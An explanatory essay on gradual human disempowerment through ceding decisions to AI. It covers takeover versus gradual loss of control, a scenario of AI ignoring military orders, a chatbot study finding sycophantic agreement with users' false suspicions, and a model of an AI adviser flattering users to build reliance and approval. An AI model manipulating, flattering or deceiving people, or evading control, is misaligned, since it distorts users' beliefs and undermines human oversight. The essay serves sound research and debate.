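# Handing Decisions to AI and the Loss of Collective Self-Government

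## What self-government is, and what it means to cede a decision

Collective self-government is a group's capacity to decide together how it is governed, and its continuing practice of doing so. A village meeting exercises it on a small scale, and an electorate with a working parliament does so on a larger one. Some researchers who study AI argue that humanity could lose it without a coup, a war or a revolt of machines. They describe people, firms and governments handing one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody can take the decisions back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this worry its usual name, and argues that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions.

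Ordinary language is too imprecise for this subject. People use "giving up control" to describe both letting a phone pick their songs and a nation letting a strongman dissolve its parliament. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on which of these it is about.

### A right, a practice and a capacity

The definition above follows *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), a paper about AI systems that act with little human direction. The paper describes collective self-governance as "the capacity and ongoing act of deciding collectively how to govern one's community", where the community may be a neighbourhood, a state or human societies at large. The paper's source for this is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Democracy*, by the philosophers Tom Christiano and Sameer Bajaj.

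Christiano and Bajaj define democracy as a method of making decisions that bind a whole group, in which the participants are equal in some way at an essential stage. Self-government is broader than democracy. Many philosophers hold that a political community can exercise its right to determine its own affairs by setting up non-democratic institutions, and John Locke thought a people could choose a monarchy by majority vote. So a people does not stop governing itself merely because most of its members cannot vote on most decisions.

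Self-government involves a right to decide, a practice of deciding, and a capacity to decide differently. To have the right is to be recognised as entitled to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which this right includes, within limits, a right to decide badly. A person may make some poor choices about his or her own life, and a group may make some about the activities its members share. Anyone who accepts this view must also accept that a person or group loses something by handing decisions over, even if the decisions improve.

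The practice of self-government is what Chan and colleagues mean by an "ongoing act". Citizens vote, argue over budgets and question officials year after year. A parliament that has not met for twenty years may still have the right to legislate, and perhaps its members still have the ability, but they no longer practice self-government.

The capacity to decide differently is the hardest of these to see from outside. It takes knowledge, a workable alternative, and somebody who will carry out the new decision. Chan and colleagues add that self-governance requires people to understand why decisions come out as they do. They draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who calls this the publicity requirement and argues that without it, consent no longer makes authority legitimate. Understanding also has a practical use, since residents who cannot find out why a tax went up are badly placed to say what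 should have happened instead.

One objection is that humanity does not govern itself now. It has never voted on anything as a body, and a great many people live under governments they cannot remove. Even in a democracy, the outvoted live under rules that others chose, which Christiano and Bajaj treat as a serious difficulty for any theory that grounds democracy in each person's liberty. The objection is fair, and it limits what the argument can claim. The influence people could lose over the institutions they live under is already partial and very uneven. Kulveit and colleagues call economies, cultures and states "fairly aligned" with what people want, but they do not claim that these systems are just or satisfy everyone.

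### Ceding a decision

People cede a decision to AI when they let an AI system settle a matter and no longer effectively review or change the result. A right of appeal that nobody has the time or knowledge to use does not count as effective review. The table compares ceding with four relations that people easily confuse with it.

| Relation | Who settles the matter | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
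| Using a tool | The person, who also chooses the steps | Everything they could do before |
| Taking advice | The person, after seeing a recommendation | Ignore it |
| Delegating with review | The AI system, within a remit | Check the result, reverse it, end the arrangement |
| Ceding | The AI system | Little in practice, perhaps a good deal on paper |
| Being overpowered | The AI system or whoever commands it, by force or deceit | Nothing, and they never agreed to it |

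A system can go from tool to delegate without anyone noticing the change. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and returns the review, so the user neither needs nor gets to say which papers matter. This system has two of the properties Chan and colleagues use to describe agency: it reaches a goal without being told how, and it acts without a human in between. Neither property amounts to ceding the decision, because the user can still read the review and reject it. Ceding begins when the user stops reading the review or can no longer tell a good one from a bad one.

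Ceding a decision differs from being overpowered because somebody, at some point, agreed to it. Chan and colleagues argue that handing power to AI systems is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. This is reason for hope, since a people can refuse to hand over power that nobody has seized. That hope is weaker where refusing is hard, as it is for a firm whose competitors have all automated, because it becomes difficult to tell whether power is being given up or lost.

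### Four cases

A driver who follows satellite navigation through a strange city is taking advice, because the software recommends a route and the driver still turns the wheel. A driver who never learned to read a map is less able to resist that advice, though signposts and passers-by can still help. Nothing collective is at stake in one car. But if most cars in a town run the same software, it determines how much traffic each street carries, which the council used to control with one-way signs and speed bumps. The drivers didn't cede that decision, because it was never theirs. The council can still put up a barrier if it notices the change. The larger worry is that the public could lose control of other matters in the same way, through many people each taking advice.

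Elected politicians can give up individual decisions and still control how they are made. Many governments have deliberately let an independent central bank set interest rates, and a finance minister who dislikes a rate rise cannot reverse it. But politicians still write the bank's mandate, have a hand in choosing its governors, and can amend the statute. If ceding meant having no say over single results, much of modern government would count as ceded, including the courts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise holds that meaningful human agency requires a practical ability to shape the important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but not supervision of every action.

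So being able to "change the result" has to include being able to change the rule or replace the decider soon enough to matter. By that standard, the central bank is a delegate. If an AI system replaced the bank under the same statute, the legislature's legal powers would be the same. Whether this would still be delegation depends on whether legislators could tell if a bad outcome came from bad luck or a bad model, and whether there were still economists who could set rates without the system.

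A mayor who signs whatever an AI system drafts, without reviewing it, has ceded those decisions on the town's behalf, probably without telling anyone. The mayor still has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but no longer has real authority, the effective control over what gets decided. This may be quite easy to undo, since the mayor could start reading the drafts or the voters could elect someone who will. It gets harder once the officials who used to do the drafting have left and no candidate knows another way to run the office.

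In the last case, a town votes to let an AI system set its taxes. Chan and colleagues use tax policy as their example of people ceding power to a particular system by a decision rather than gradually. If the vote was fair, the town fully exercised its right to govern itself. Whether it delegated the decision or gave it up depends on the terms. It delegated the decision if the arrangement must be renewed each year, reasons are published, and a tax office can take over again. If the town binds itself permanently or lets the tax office go, the vote was its last act of self-government on taxes, because self-government is ongoing and the town consented only once. Whether a town may do that to itself and to residents not yet born is a separate question.

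### When a loss is permanent

Most ceding of decisions is reversible, and much of it does no harm. The argument here concerns irreversible loss, so it needs a test for when a loss is irreversible. In an October 2026 paper on how AI could contribute to human extinction or comparably final outcomes, Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and no realistic means of restoring it remains. Dependence alone does not meet this test, nor does temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control. Both conditions could hold even if people remained numerous and well off.

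In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, H is how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is the probability that they avoid permanent loss, given some process already under way. A country under an occupation that will end within a year has a low H and a high Q. If a country's citizens still settle every large question, but the last people able to run its water supply, courts and army without AI are retiring, its H is high and its Q may be low. The argument is about this second kind of country, and it applies even if nobody living there feels powerless. Neither quantity has an agreed measure. Sienicki and Sienicki offer H as conceptual shorthand, and they warn that a low value of either does not show that permanent loss has happened.

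The difficult word in the test is "realistic". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a future AI infrastructure to the power grid, which no society can shut off without immense harm. Any government may legally switch off its grid, but none could do so for long and remain a government. Sienicki and Sienicki set no threshold for deciding whether a people has realistic means of taking its decisions back if it could do so only by accepting a famine. A workable reading is that the means are realistic if a population that wanted to use them could do so without intolerable harm. On this reading, whether the loss of a decision is permanent depends partly on how much harm reversing it would cause.

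Permanence is also hard to prove, because we can observe only how long a loss has lasted so far. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapsed society's failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible, and the same holds for lost influence. Anyone who claims that a loss of influence is permanent has to explain why it could not be reversed later. Many past despotisms fell, which is a reason to be cautious about such claims. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those regimes all relied on human beings, and that AI could remove the limit this reliance placed on them.

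### Where the idea comes from

Warnings of this kind predate today's AI systems. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes one that humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that it has no practical choice left, without either handing over power or having it seized. The passage comes from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber, and writers on technology still quote it despite its author. A milder warning concerns the loss of human competence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement. As *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) summarises it, people gradually lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed enfeeblement as a distinct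 type of risk, included impaired institutional judgment in it, and proposed tracking attention span, numeracy and literacy to detect a decline.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (not the philosopher Tom Christiano), shifted the subject from skill to control. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow catastrophe he called "going out with a whimper". Machine learning makes it far easier to pursue measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals behind them, such as fewer crimes. Human reasoning gradually becomes unable to compete with systems refined by trial and error to meet the measurable goals, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that once people have delegated most of the world's work to AI systems, they eventually cannot reverse the change, because almost everything doing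 work in the world would oppose it. Two years later, Chan and colleagues framed the problem as one of self-government. They addressed fairness and accountability researchers, who already studied how automated decisions disempower individuals, and asked what happens when a whole community loses its say.

Kulveit and colleagues then argued that institutions serve people because they depend on people's labour and thought. David Krueger co-authored both that paper and the one by Chan and colleagues. In the first half of 2026, Woodhouse quoted Krueger in *The Slow Way*, a journalist's newsletter: "We just need to stop." In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers put odds on human extinction. On 19 October, CBS News covered the slower scenario in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of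 may be the hardest to stop* (2026). The argument now has an audience beyond specialists, though news coverage is not evidence that the thesis is true.

### Ceding power and losing it in a takeover

People tend to associate the figures that Axios reported, 10 or 20 per cent and sometimes far higher, with a takeover, in which one AI system or several acting together gain a sudden advantage, perhaps after a period of deception, and use it against people's will. A takeover requires systems with aims opposed to ours and the ability to win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without either, through incremental improvements in AI and with no coordinated power-seeking by any machine. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a military version, in which commanders come to rely on automated defences because a force without AI would lose to one that has it. No one can then safely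 remove those defences, even though no AI system has seized control.

The practical differences between an AI takeover and a gradual handover of decisions are large. A takeover is an event, and survivors would know it had happened. Tests for deception and secure containment directly address that risk, but they do little for a city government whose staff no longer know how to write its budget. Most people would also share an interest in preventing a takeover, whereas many people gain from each step of a gradual handover, some of them a great deal, and they will defend what they have gained.

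The same fact can lower one of the two risks and raise the other. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are still too unreliable to carry out a takeover, and that most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them, which is what Skorburg fears. The two risks can also combine. Christiano paired his "whimper" with a "bang", in which society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing at once, and then they fail. He also allowed for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

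Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability of a permanent, existential outcome as the sum of two terms, one for outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one for outcomes that do not. Gradual loss of self-government belongs in the second term. An analyst who estimates only the odds of disaster sets the second term to zero, usually without giving a reason.

### The argument in six premises

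Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. People and institutions will hand over a growing share of important decisions to AI systems, for reasons that make sense one at a time.
2. Past some share, the public loses its judgment, its real authority and its leverage, meaning the influence people have over institutions that need their work, taxes, service or consent.
3. Well-behaved AI systems, which do what their users want, do not by themselves prevent this.
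4. The power given up either leaves human hands or gathers in a small group.
5. Whoever or whatever then holds the power can make its values last.
6. This would be a grave loss even if the decisions were good.

The first premise is the easiest to believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the process as an accumulation of "individually rational choices", and little in it requires anyone to be foolish. The second premise is much harder to believe. People have delegated to experts, civil servants and markets for centuries and have often kept the power to change course. A critic can therefore accept the first premise and still deny that any dangerous threshold exists, and nobody has located one. The third premise rules out the otherwise natural solution, which is to build AI systems that serve people faithfully and leave the rest to them.

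The two outcomes in the fourth premise come from Chan and colleagues, who feared that power would either drift away from all humans or become further concentrated in a "coding elite" of developers, executives and investors. Power could also spread out again if each person had an AI representative that bargained faithfully for them, so a defender of the argument has to show why this is unlikely or would not be enough. Without the fifth premise, the loss might be severe but temporary, as the rule of past elites has been.

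The sixth premise is a claim about value, so no measurement can settle it. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pure instrumentalists, judge a way of making political decisions only by its results, and they would reject the premise as it stands. They could still accept the other five and be alarmed, because a people that can no longer change its decisions has no remedy if those decisions start to produce bad results.

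## Why people and institutions hand over decisions, and when others must follow

The argument's first premise is that people and institutions will hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. Some of their reasons would apply even to an organisation with no rivals. Others arise only because someone else has already handed decisions over, and an organisation under this pressure may follow against its better judgment.

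### The pressures

The most obvious reason to hand decisions to AI is to save money. A system that acts on its own needs fewer staff, and Chan and colleagues expect firms that deploy such systems to make more profit than competitors that don't. An insurer whose AI system drafts quotes must still pay staff to approve them. If the system sends the quotes itself, the insurer saves most of those wages, so a good part of the saving comes from dropping the review. Handing over decisions sometimes improves them too, because a system given only a goal can search a wider range of solutions, including some that no human would have tried. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in a match that included one apparently confusing move. A supervisor who could veto the program's moves might well have blocked that one.

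Kulveit and colleagues give speed and scale as further reasons for handing decisions to AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night in every country where it does business, whereas each new human expert takes years to train. Human reviewers can't keep up with that volume, so the firm must either slow the system down or review less. The law also requires employers to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and to keep workplaces safe. AI systems bring few comparable obligations, so a firm may automate a job that a person does equally well.

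Competition also pressures institutions to hand over decisions. Suppose one lender stops having staff review its loans and cuts its interest rates. A rival that keeps its reviewers has higher costs and loses borrowers, because they can compare rates but can't see the review. The rival's managers may value the review and still be unable to charge for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can no longer compete, and investors to move their money to firms that automate.

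The same process occurs between states, which have no regulator above them. Chan and colleagues give the example of an army fielding a system that isn't slowed by human decision-making. Its adversaries may feel forced to do the same, whatever they think of the risks. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to economic planning and diplomacy. They also identify a motive unrelated to rivalry, which is that AI administrators, provided a government can control them, don't take bribes, build their own following or defy orders on grounds of conscience.

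People also hand over decisions because it is convenient, even without pressure from competitors. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes offices where the recommendation is clear, time is short and questioning the system means extra work, so people get used to deferring without ever deciding to give up control. Sometimes companies have no choice about adopting AI. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of more than twenty companies for MIT, Armstrong and Shah (2026) found generative AI features appearing in software that the companies already ran.

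Expecting AI to take over a job can also lead people to hand it over, because they stop investing in human skill before the AI is any good. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a law firm expects AI to review contracts within five years, it has less reason to train juniors to do so now, and students have less reason to learn. Five years later, few people can do the job, and the firm gives it to AI even if the AI is mediocre. Armstrong and Shah saw a small version of this in companies' own AI expertise. One staffing company built a tool for writing job descriptions to gain experience, even though it expected to be able to buy one for less later. Over time, the companies in the study became less willing to fund such projects. Most bought ready-made tools instead, and the expertise built up in the firms that sold them.

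### Individual gain and shared loss

Decisions that make sense for each institution can leave all of them worse off. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 public agencies each choose whether to hand their decisions over to AI systems. An agency that does so gains 3 points on its own measure of budget and performance. Each handover also lowers every agency's score by 0.05, including that of the agency that made it, perhaps because it shrinks the pool of trained officials from which they all hire. Each agency therefore gains 2.95 points by handing over, whatever the others do, but if all 100 do it, each ends up 2 points worse off than if none had.

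If *k* agencies have ceded, each of them ends up with 3 − 0.05*k*, and each agency that has held out ends up with −0.05*k*.

| Agencies that have ceded | Result for one that has ceded | Result for one that has held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 10 | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| 60 | 0 | −3.00 |
| 99 | −1.95 | −4.95 |
| 100 | −2.00 | – |

An agency that cedes is 2.95 better off whatever the others do, because it gains 3 and loses only 0.05, its share of the harm it causes. So all hundred agencies cede, and each ends up at minus 2, although each would have had 0 if none had ceded. Even the first handover does net harm, since one agency gains 3 while the hundred together lose 5. But this is hard to see early on, because an evaluator who studied the first ten agencies to cede would find each of them 2.5 better off than before. The evaluator would also find them 3 better off than the agencies that had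 not ceded, and that gap would remain until every agency had ceded.

The result depends on the size of the shared harm. If each handover harmed every agency by less than 0.03, all of them would still gain after all had ceded. If it harmed them by more than 3, no agency would cede. The trap exists between these two limits, and adding agencies reduces the lower one because more of them contribute to the harm. Nobody knows how large the real harm is, so the example shows only that the trap is possible. Chan and colleagues make the same point without numbers when they suggest that collective disempowerment might not be a large enough risk for any single party to worry about.

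A ministry in charge of all 100 agencies would forbid the handovers, because the full cost of 5 exceeds the gain of 3. This is a familiar remedy for the trap within one country, but competing states have no such ministry and would need a treaty that each could trust the others to keep.

### When others must follow

In the example, the pressure to cede decisions is always 2.95, whether no other agency has ceded or all of them have, so no agency cedes because others did. The worry about competition, by contrast, is that the pressure grows as more institutions cede, and that beyond some "significant share" the rest have little choice.

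For this argument, the share of decisions handed to AI is significant if institutions that would rather keep making their own decisions can no longer sustain doing so, or if those that have handed decisions over can no longer take them back. A simple count of decisions doesn't measure this, because spam filters make far more decisions than a parliament does without making anyone less free.

The standard model of how people follow one another comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It covers choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

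Granovetter's example of 100 people in a square also works with 100 agencies. Each agency has a threshold, the number of others that must cede their decisions before it does, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one agency at each. The agency with threshold 0 cedes regardless of the others, perhaps because it has run out of money. That is enough for the agency with threshold 1, the two together are enough for the agency with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have ceded. If the agency with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first agency would cede, because every other agency would need at least two to go first.

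The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second. A survey of the agencies' attitudes would show almost no difference between the groups, yet every agency cedes in the first and only one does in the second. In Granovetter's version, newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In general, let *F(x)* be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below *x*, and *r(t)* the share that has acted by time *t*. Then *r(t + 1)* = *F(r(t))*, and the process settles where *F(r)* = *r*. A forecaster needs to know the exact shape of *F* around the current level of adoption, not just the average threshold. Years of low adoption are therefore weak evidence that adoption will stay low. For example, if one new agency with a threshold of 1 joined the stalled group, every other agency would follow.

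This extreme sensitivity comes partly from assuming that everyone acts with perfect consistency. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed that assumption by giving each simulated person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the number of others acting nears the threshold. At one of their settings, someone with a threshold of 2 per cent who sees 1 per cent acting will join with a probability of about 0.45, so the gap that stopped Granovetter's riot would seldom stop it for long. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, especially in larger groups. Some groups with too few people willing to start began acting anyway, by chance. Real agencies have new directors, budget crises and the occasional enthusiast, so they probably resemble these simulated people more than Granovetter's. That makes a tipping point somewhat easier to predict for anyone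 who knows roughly how the thresholds are spread, but for AI we can only guess at that spread.

Neither model makes a handover permanent. Granovetter's simple version does not consider that anyone might later drop out. Suppose agencies could go back, and each did so as soon as fewer others remained than its threshold requires. The agency that moved first could then reverse the whole handover by withdrawing for good. The agency with threshold 99 would see only 98 others and leave, the agency with threshold 98 would then see only 97, and so on until none remained.

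A tipping point is hard to reverse if handing decisions to AI changes agencies' thresholds for switching. An agency might hand over decisions once 40 others have, then dismiss its staff and let a supplier redesign its records. It might then be unwilling to return unless 90 others went first. If most agencies are like this, those that do return will be too few to make others follow. The loss of training courses matters most at this point, because a course that closed for lack of students cannot supply the staff needed for a return.

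### How far the handover has gone

Firms' use of AI is growing quickly from a low base. The OECD (2026) reports that, across the member countries with data, 20.2 per cent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.7 per cent in 2023. The share was 52 per cent among large firms and 17.4 per cent among small ones. Some of the fastest growth was in industries that had lagged, such as construction and hospitality.

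Other surveys produce far higher numbers. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's school of public affairs, cites a figure of 88 per cent for organisations using AI in some capacity. The results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. Inc. Arabia describes a separate OECD survey, with respondents from online platforms, in which 61 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used at least one AI application. Of those users, 76 per cent relied on basic tools for isolated functions.

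These adoption figures don't measure how many firms have handed decisions to AI. They count a bakery that asks a chatbot for menu ideas the same as a bank whose system approves loans that no employee reads. They only set an upper limit on the share of firms that could have handed over decisions, which was about one in five in 2025 on the OECD's main series.

Adoption figures also don't show how much human review remains once a system is running. For example, a health authority might let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit and loosen its oversight in stages. A physician would have to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, then review each one after the system had issued it for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. In the previous section's terms, the system would give advice for the first 100 patients and be a delegate after that.

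The control that a weekly sample preserves depends on its size and on the kind of error. Suppose a physician checks 30 prescriptions a week and spots any mistake among them. A fault that affects one prescription in 100 has about a 26 per cent chance of showing up in a given week, and about a 95 per cent chance within ten weeks. A fault that affects one in 1,000 has about a 3 per cent chance each week. That may be adequate for acne creams, as long as plenty of doctors can still treat acne. Such a scheme would be delegation with review, but it would no longer be that if the authority went straight to the final stage for more dangerous drugs.

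The Collective Intelligence Project's recurring survey, Global Dialogues, gives some evidence of whether the public would accept handing government decisions to AI. In its ninth round, 36.6 per cent of 1,103 participants from 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers 2025, reports almost the same figure, 37 per cent. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly from round to round between March and August 2025, but small changes mean little with about 1,000 people in each round.

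The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports much higher agreement, 58 per cent, in reference to local elected representatives. The 2025 index gives the same percentage for people who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, so this may be a mix-up between two questions. The lower figure is safer because it recurs across rounds.

Agreeing that AI could make better decisions than politicians is very different from wanting it to decide. Fewer people agree when the question is closer to handing over decisions. In *Democracy and AI*, 28 per cent of those asked would let an AI system go against existing rules or officials when its own calculations promise a better result. Many people are also dissatisfied with the politicians to whom AI is being compared. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that only 31 per cent of people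 in its member countries feel the political system gives people like them a say. This dissatisfaction predates chatbots. Landi (2019), in *A quarter of Europeans trust AI more than politicians*, reported a survey in which a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to make important political decisions.

Other surveys show a good deal of suspicion. In a YouGov (2026) survey, 23 per cent of American adults said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 per cent said not much or not at all. When the OECD asked people about government agencies that use AI, 37 per cent were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas and 36 per cent were not. So a large minority expects the state to hand over decisions that matter, whether or not they approve.

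### Whether anyone has to follow

Critics call arguments like this one technologically deterministic. They say that talk of unstoppable progress excuses the people who build the systems, makes regulation look pointless, and neglects the social arrangements that shape how people use a technology. Chan and colleagues accept that these are real dangers. They reply that ceding power would be a collective human choice, and that a person can campaign to ban some uses of AI while preparing for the harm if the campaign fails.

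This correctly answers the charge of inevitability, but it offers less comfort than it seems to. In the example of the 100 agencies, every agency chooses freely and all of them end up worse off. The head of one agency, told that ceding is a choice, could truthfully answer that refusing would leave the agency 2.95 worse off and wouldn't stop the other 99 from ceding. The agencies would have to choose together to change the outcome, and the determinist wrongly assumes that they can't.

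Evidence from companies gives the critics more support. Armstrong and Shah found that organisations varied widely in how they chose to use generative AI, even though business leaders and policymakers talk about it almost as if it were a hurricane, something to prepare for but not to shape. If competition were already dictating firms' choices, one would expect less variation. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that holdouts will eventually be displaced remains a prediction.

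The slow spread of AI through institutions also weakens the claim that they are under pressure to adopt it, at least for now. Columbia SIPA cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which companies reported a productivity gain of just 1.8 per cent from AI in 2025. A firm that forgoes a gain of that size is not about to go out of business. Heavily regulated and unionised workplaces in particular have often spent money on AI without changing how they operate. Armstrong and Shah note that companies were slow to adopt an older technology, software "bots" that carry out routine office tasks, partly because the routines kept changing. Chan and colleagues, however, considered the objection that unreliable systems would put buyers off, and answered that hype and heavy investment tend to overcome such doubts.

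But slow growth is enough for the first premise, and the share of firms using AI more than doubled in two years. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes research at MIT that likens AI's effect on work to a rising tide rather than a crashing wave. The researchers think that by 2029 AI could complete most of the tasks they studied at a minimally sufficient quality 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Gradual change gives institutions time to adapt, provided they don't use that time to reduce their own staff.

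How employees' work changes after a firm adopts AI matters as much as how many firms adopt it. In the companies Armstrong and Shah studied, people moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Customer service staff, for example, sometimes oversaw a bot's conversation with a customer instead of holding it themselves. One technology company deliberately limited a language model to sorting customers' inquiries because it couldn't predict what the model would write. A simpler program then sent a fixed reply to each type of question. Armstrong and Shah also expect human overseers to remain essential when AI agents take on high-stakes tasks, though the companies only began discussing agents near the end of the research.

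This counts against any claim that firms have already ceded most of their decisions. It also means that a great deal depends on the supervisor. Armstrong and Shah found that supervisory jobs vary widely, from troubleshooting a complicated process to the tedium of reading machine-written text. Both formally count as human oversight. The company has delegated the work, rather than ceded it, only if the person checking it can still recognise a bad result, and that person may lose the ability after years of watching a machine do the job.

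## What reliance on AI does to people's judgment

If people who hand decisions to AI also lose the judgment they would need to take those decisions back, the handover could become permanent without anyone defending it. This is the first part of the argument's second premise. The evidence on this comes mostly from records of what people ask chatbots to decide for them and from tests of doctors who have worked with AI.

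### What people hand over in conversation

In the largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, a consumer chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for disempowerment in a narrower sense than a loss of influence over society. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

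A chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. If someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, the chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking the economy above the forest, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

A language model rated each relevant conversation for all three distortions, on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is forgiving, since a moderate case rated as severe would count as agreement. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

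The chatbot rarely invented claims outright. Far more often, a user brought a suspicion, such as that relatives were spying on them, and the chatbot enthusiastically agreed. In other conversations, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and apparently sent them. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up some 40 per cent of all use.

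These figures measure the potential for harm, not how often harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" by comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The patient is always exposed to the doctor's influence, but suffers only if the doctor misuses it. Likewise, a transcript may show that someone asked a chatbot whether to leave their husband, but it usually doesn't show what the person valued or did next. Clear signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found clear signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that a user regretted an action in 0.018 per cent. They found no clear case of a distorted value judgment. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret, and people who still hold a false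 belief don't know that it is false.

Sharma and colleagues also rated over 500,000 older conversations to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the release can't be the whole explanation. Users also talked more about personal matters, but the rate rose within those topics too. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. The sample may also have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users click to complain about them, so personal conversations become a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers don't choose between these explanations, and the data aren't sufficient to do so.

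Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more often than to the average conversation. The thumbs-up rate was lower where users had come to regret an action, but above average where they had taken on a false belief. Apparently people mark a chatbot down for the harm they notice. This matters because developers use human preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. So this part of training doesn't seem to cause the problem, but it doesn't correct it either.

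### An adviser that gains from reliance

A chatbot that can only give advice seems safe, because anyone can ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how this protection could wear away. In the model, a person makes a choice in each round. With probability *ε* the person does what the adviser recommends, and otherwise does whatever he or she would have done anyway. So *ε* is the person's reliance on the adviser, and it changes from round to round:

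*ε(t + 1)* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε(t)* + *η* × (1 − *ε(t)*)

Here *η* is how strongly a message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. A plain, helpful answer has an *η* of zero and earns full approval for its content. A flattering message that builds reliance is slightly less useful and earns *c* less approval. But reliant users question answers less and rate them higher, so each unit of reliance adds *α* to the approval in every round. The adviser's patience, *γ*, is how much it weighs approval in the next round against approval now. It is higher when the adviser has a long memory and a long relationship with the user ahead.

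By the main theorem, building reliance sets the adviser back at first and benefits it later, so it is worthwhile only if the adviser is patient enough. The threshold for patience is *γ\** = *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*)). At or below it, the adviser does best by always giving the plain answer. Above it, if reliance doesn't fade, the adviser does best by building reliance in the opening rounds, then switching to plain answers for good once another reliance-building message would lose it more than it gains.

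If *α* is 1, *c* and *η* are both 0.1, and reliance never fades, the patience threshold is 0.5. The first flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance from 0 to 0.1, which brings an extra 0.1 in every later round. Those later gains are worth 0.082 today to an adviser with a patience of 0.45, which never flatters, and 0.122 to one with a patience of 0.55, which does. For the more patient adviser, a second message raises reliance by only 0.09, because reliance has less room to grow, but is still worth 0.11. A third would be worth 0.099, just under the 0.1 loss in approval, so the adviser stops with reliance at 0.19. The first two rows of the table are Oberman's results, and the others follow from the same formulas.

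| Patience | Reliance-building messages | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

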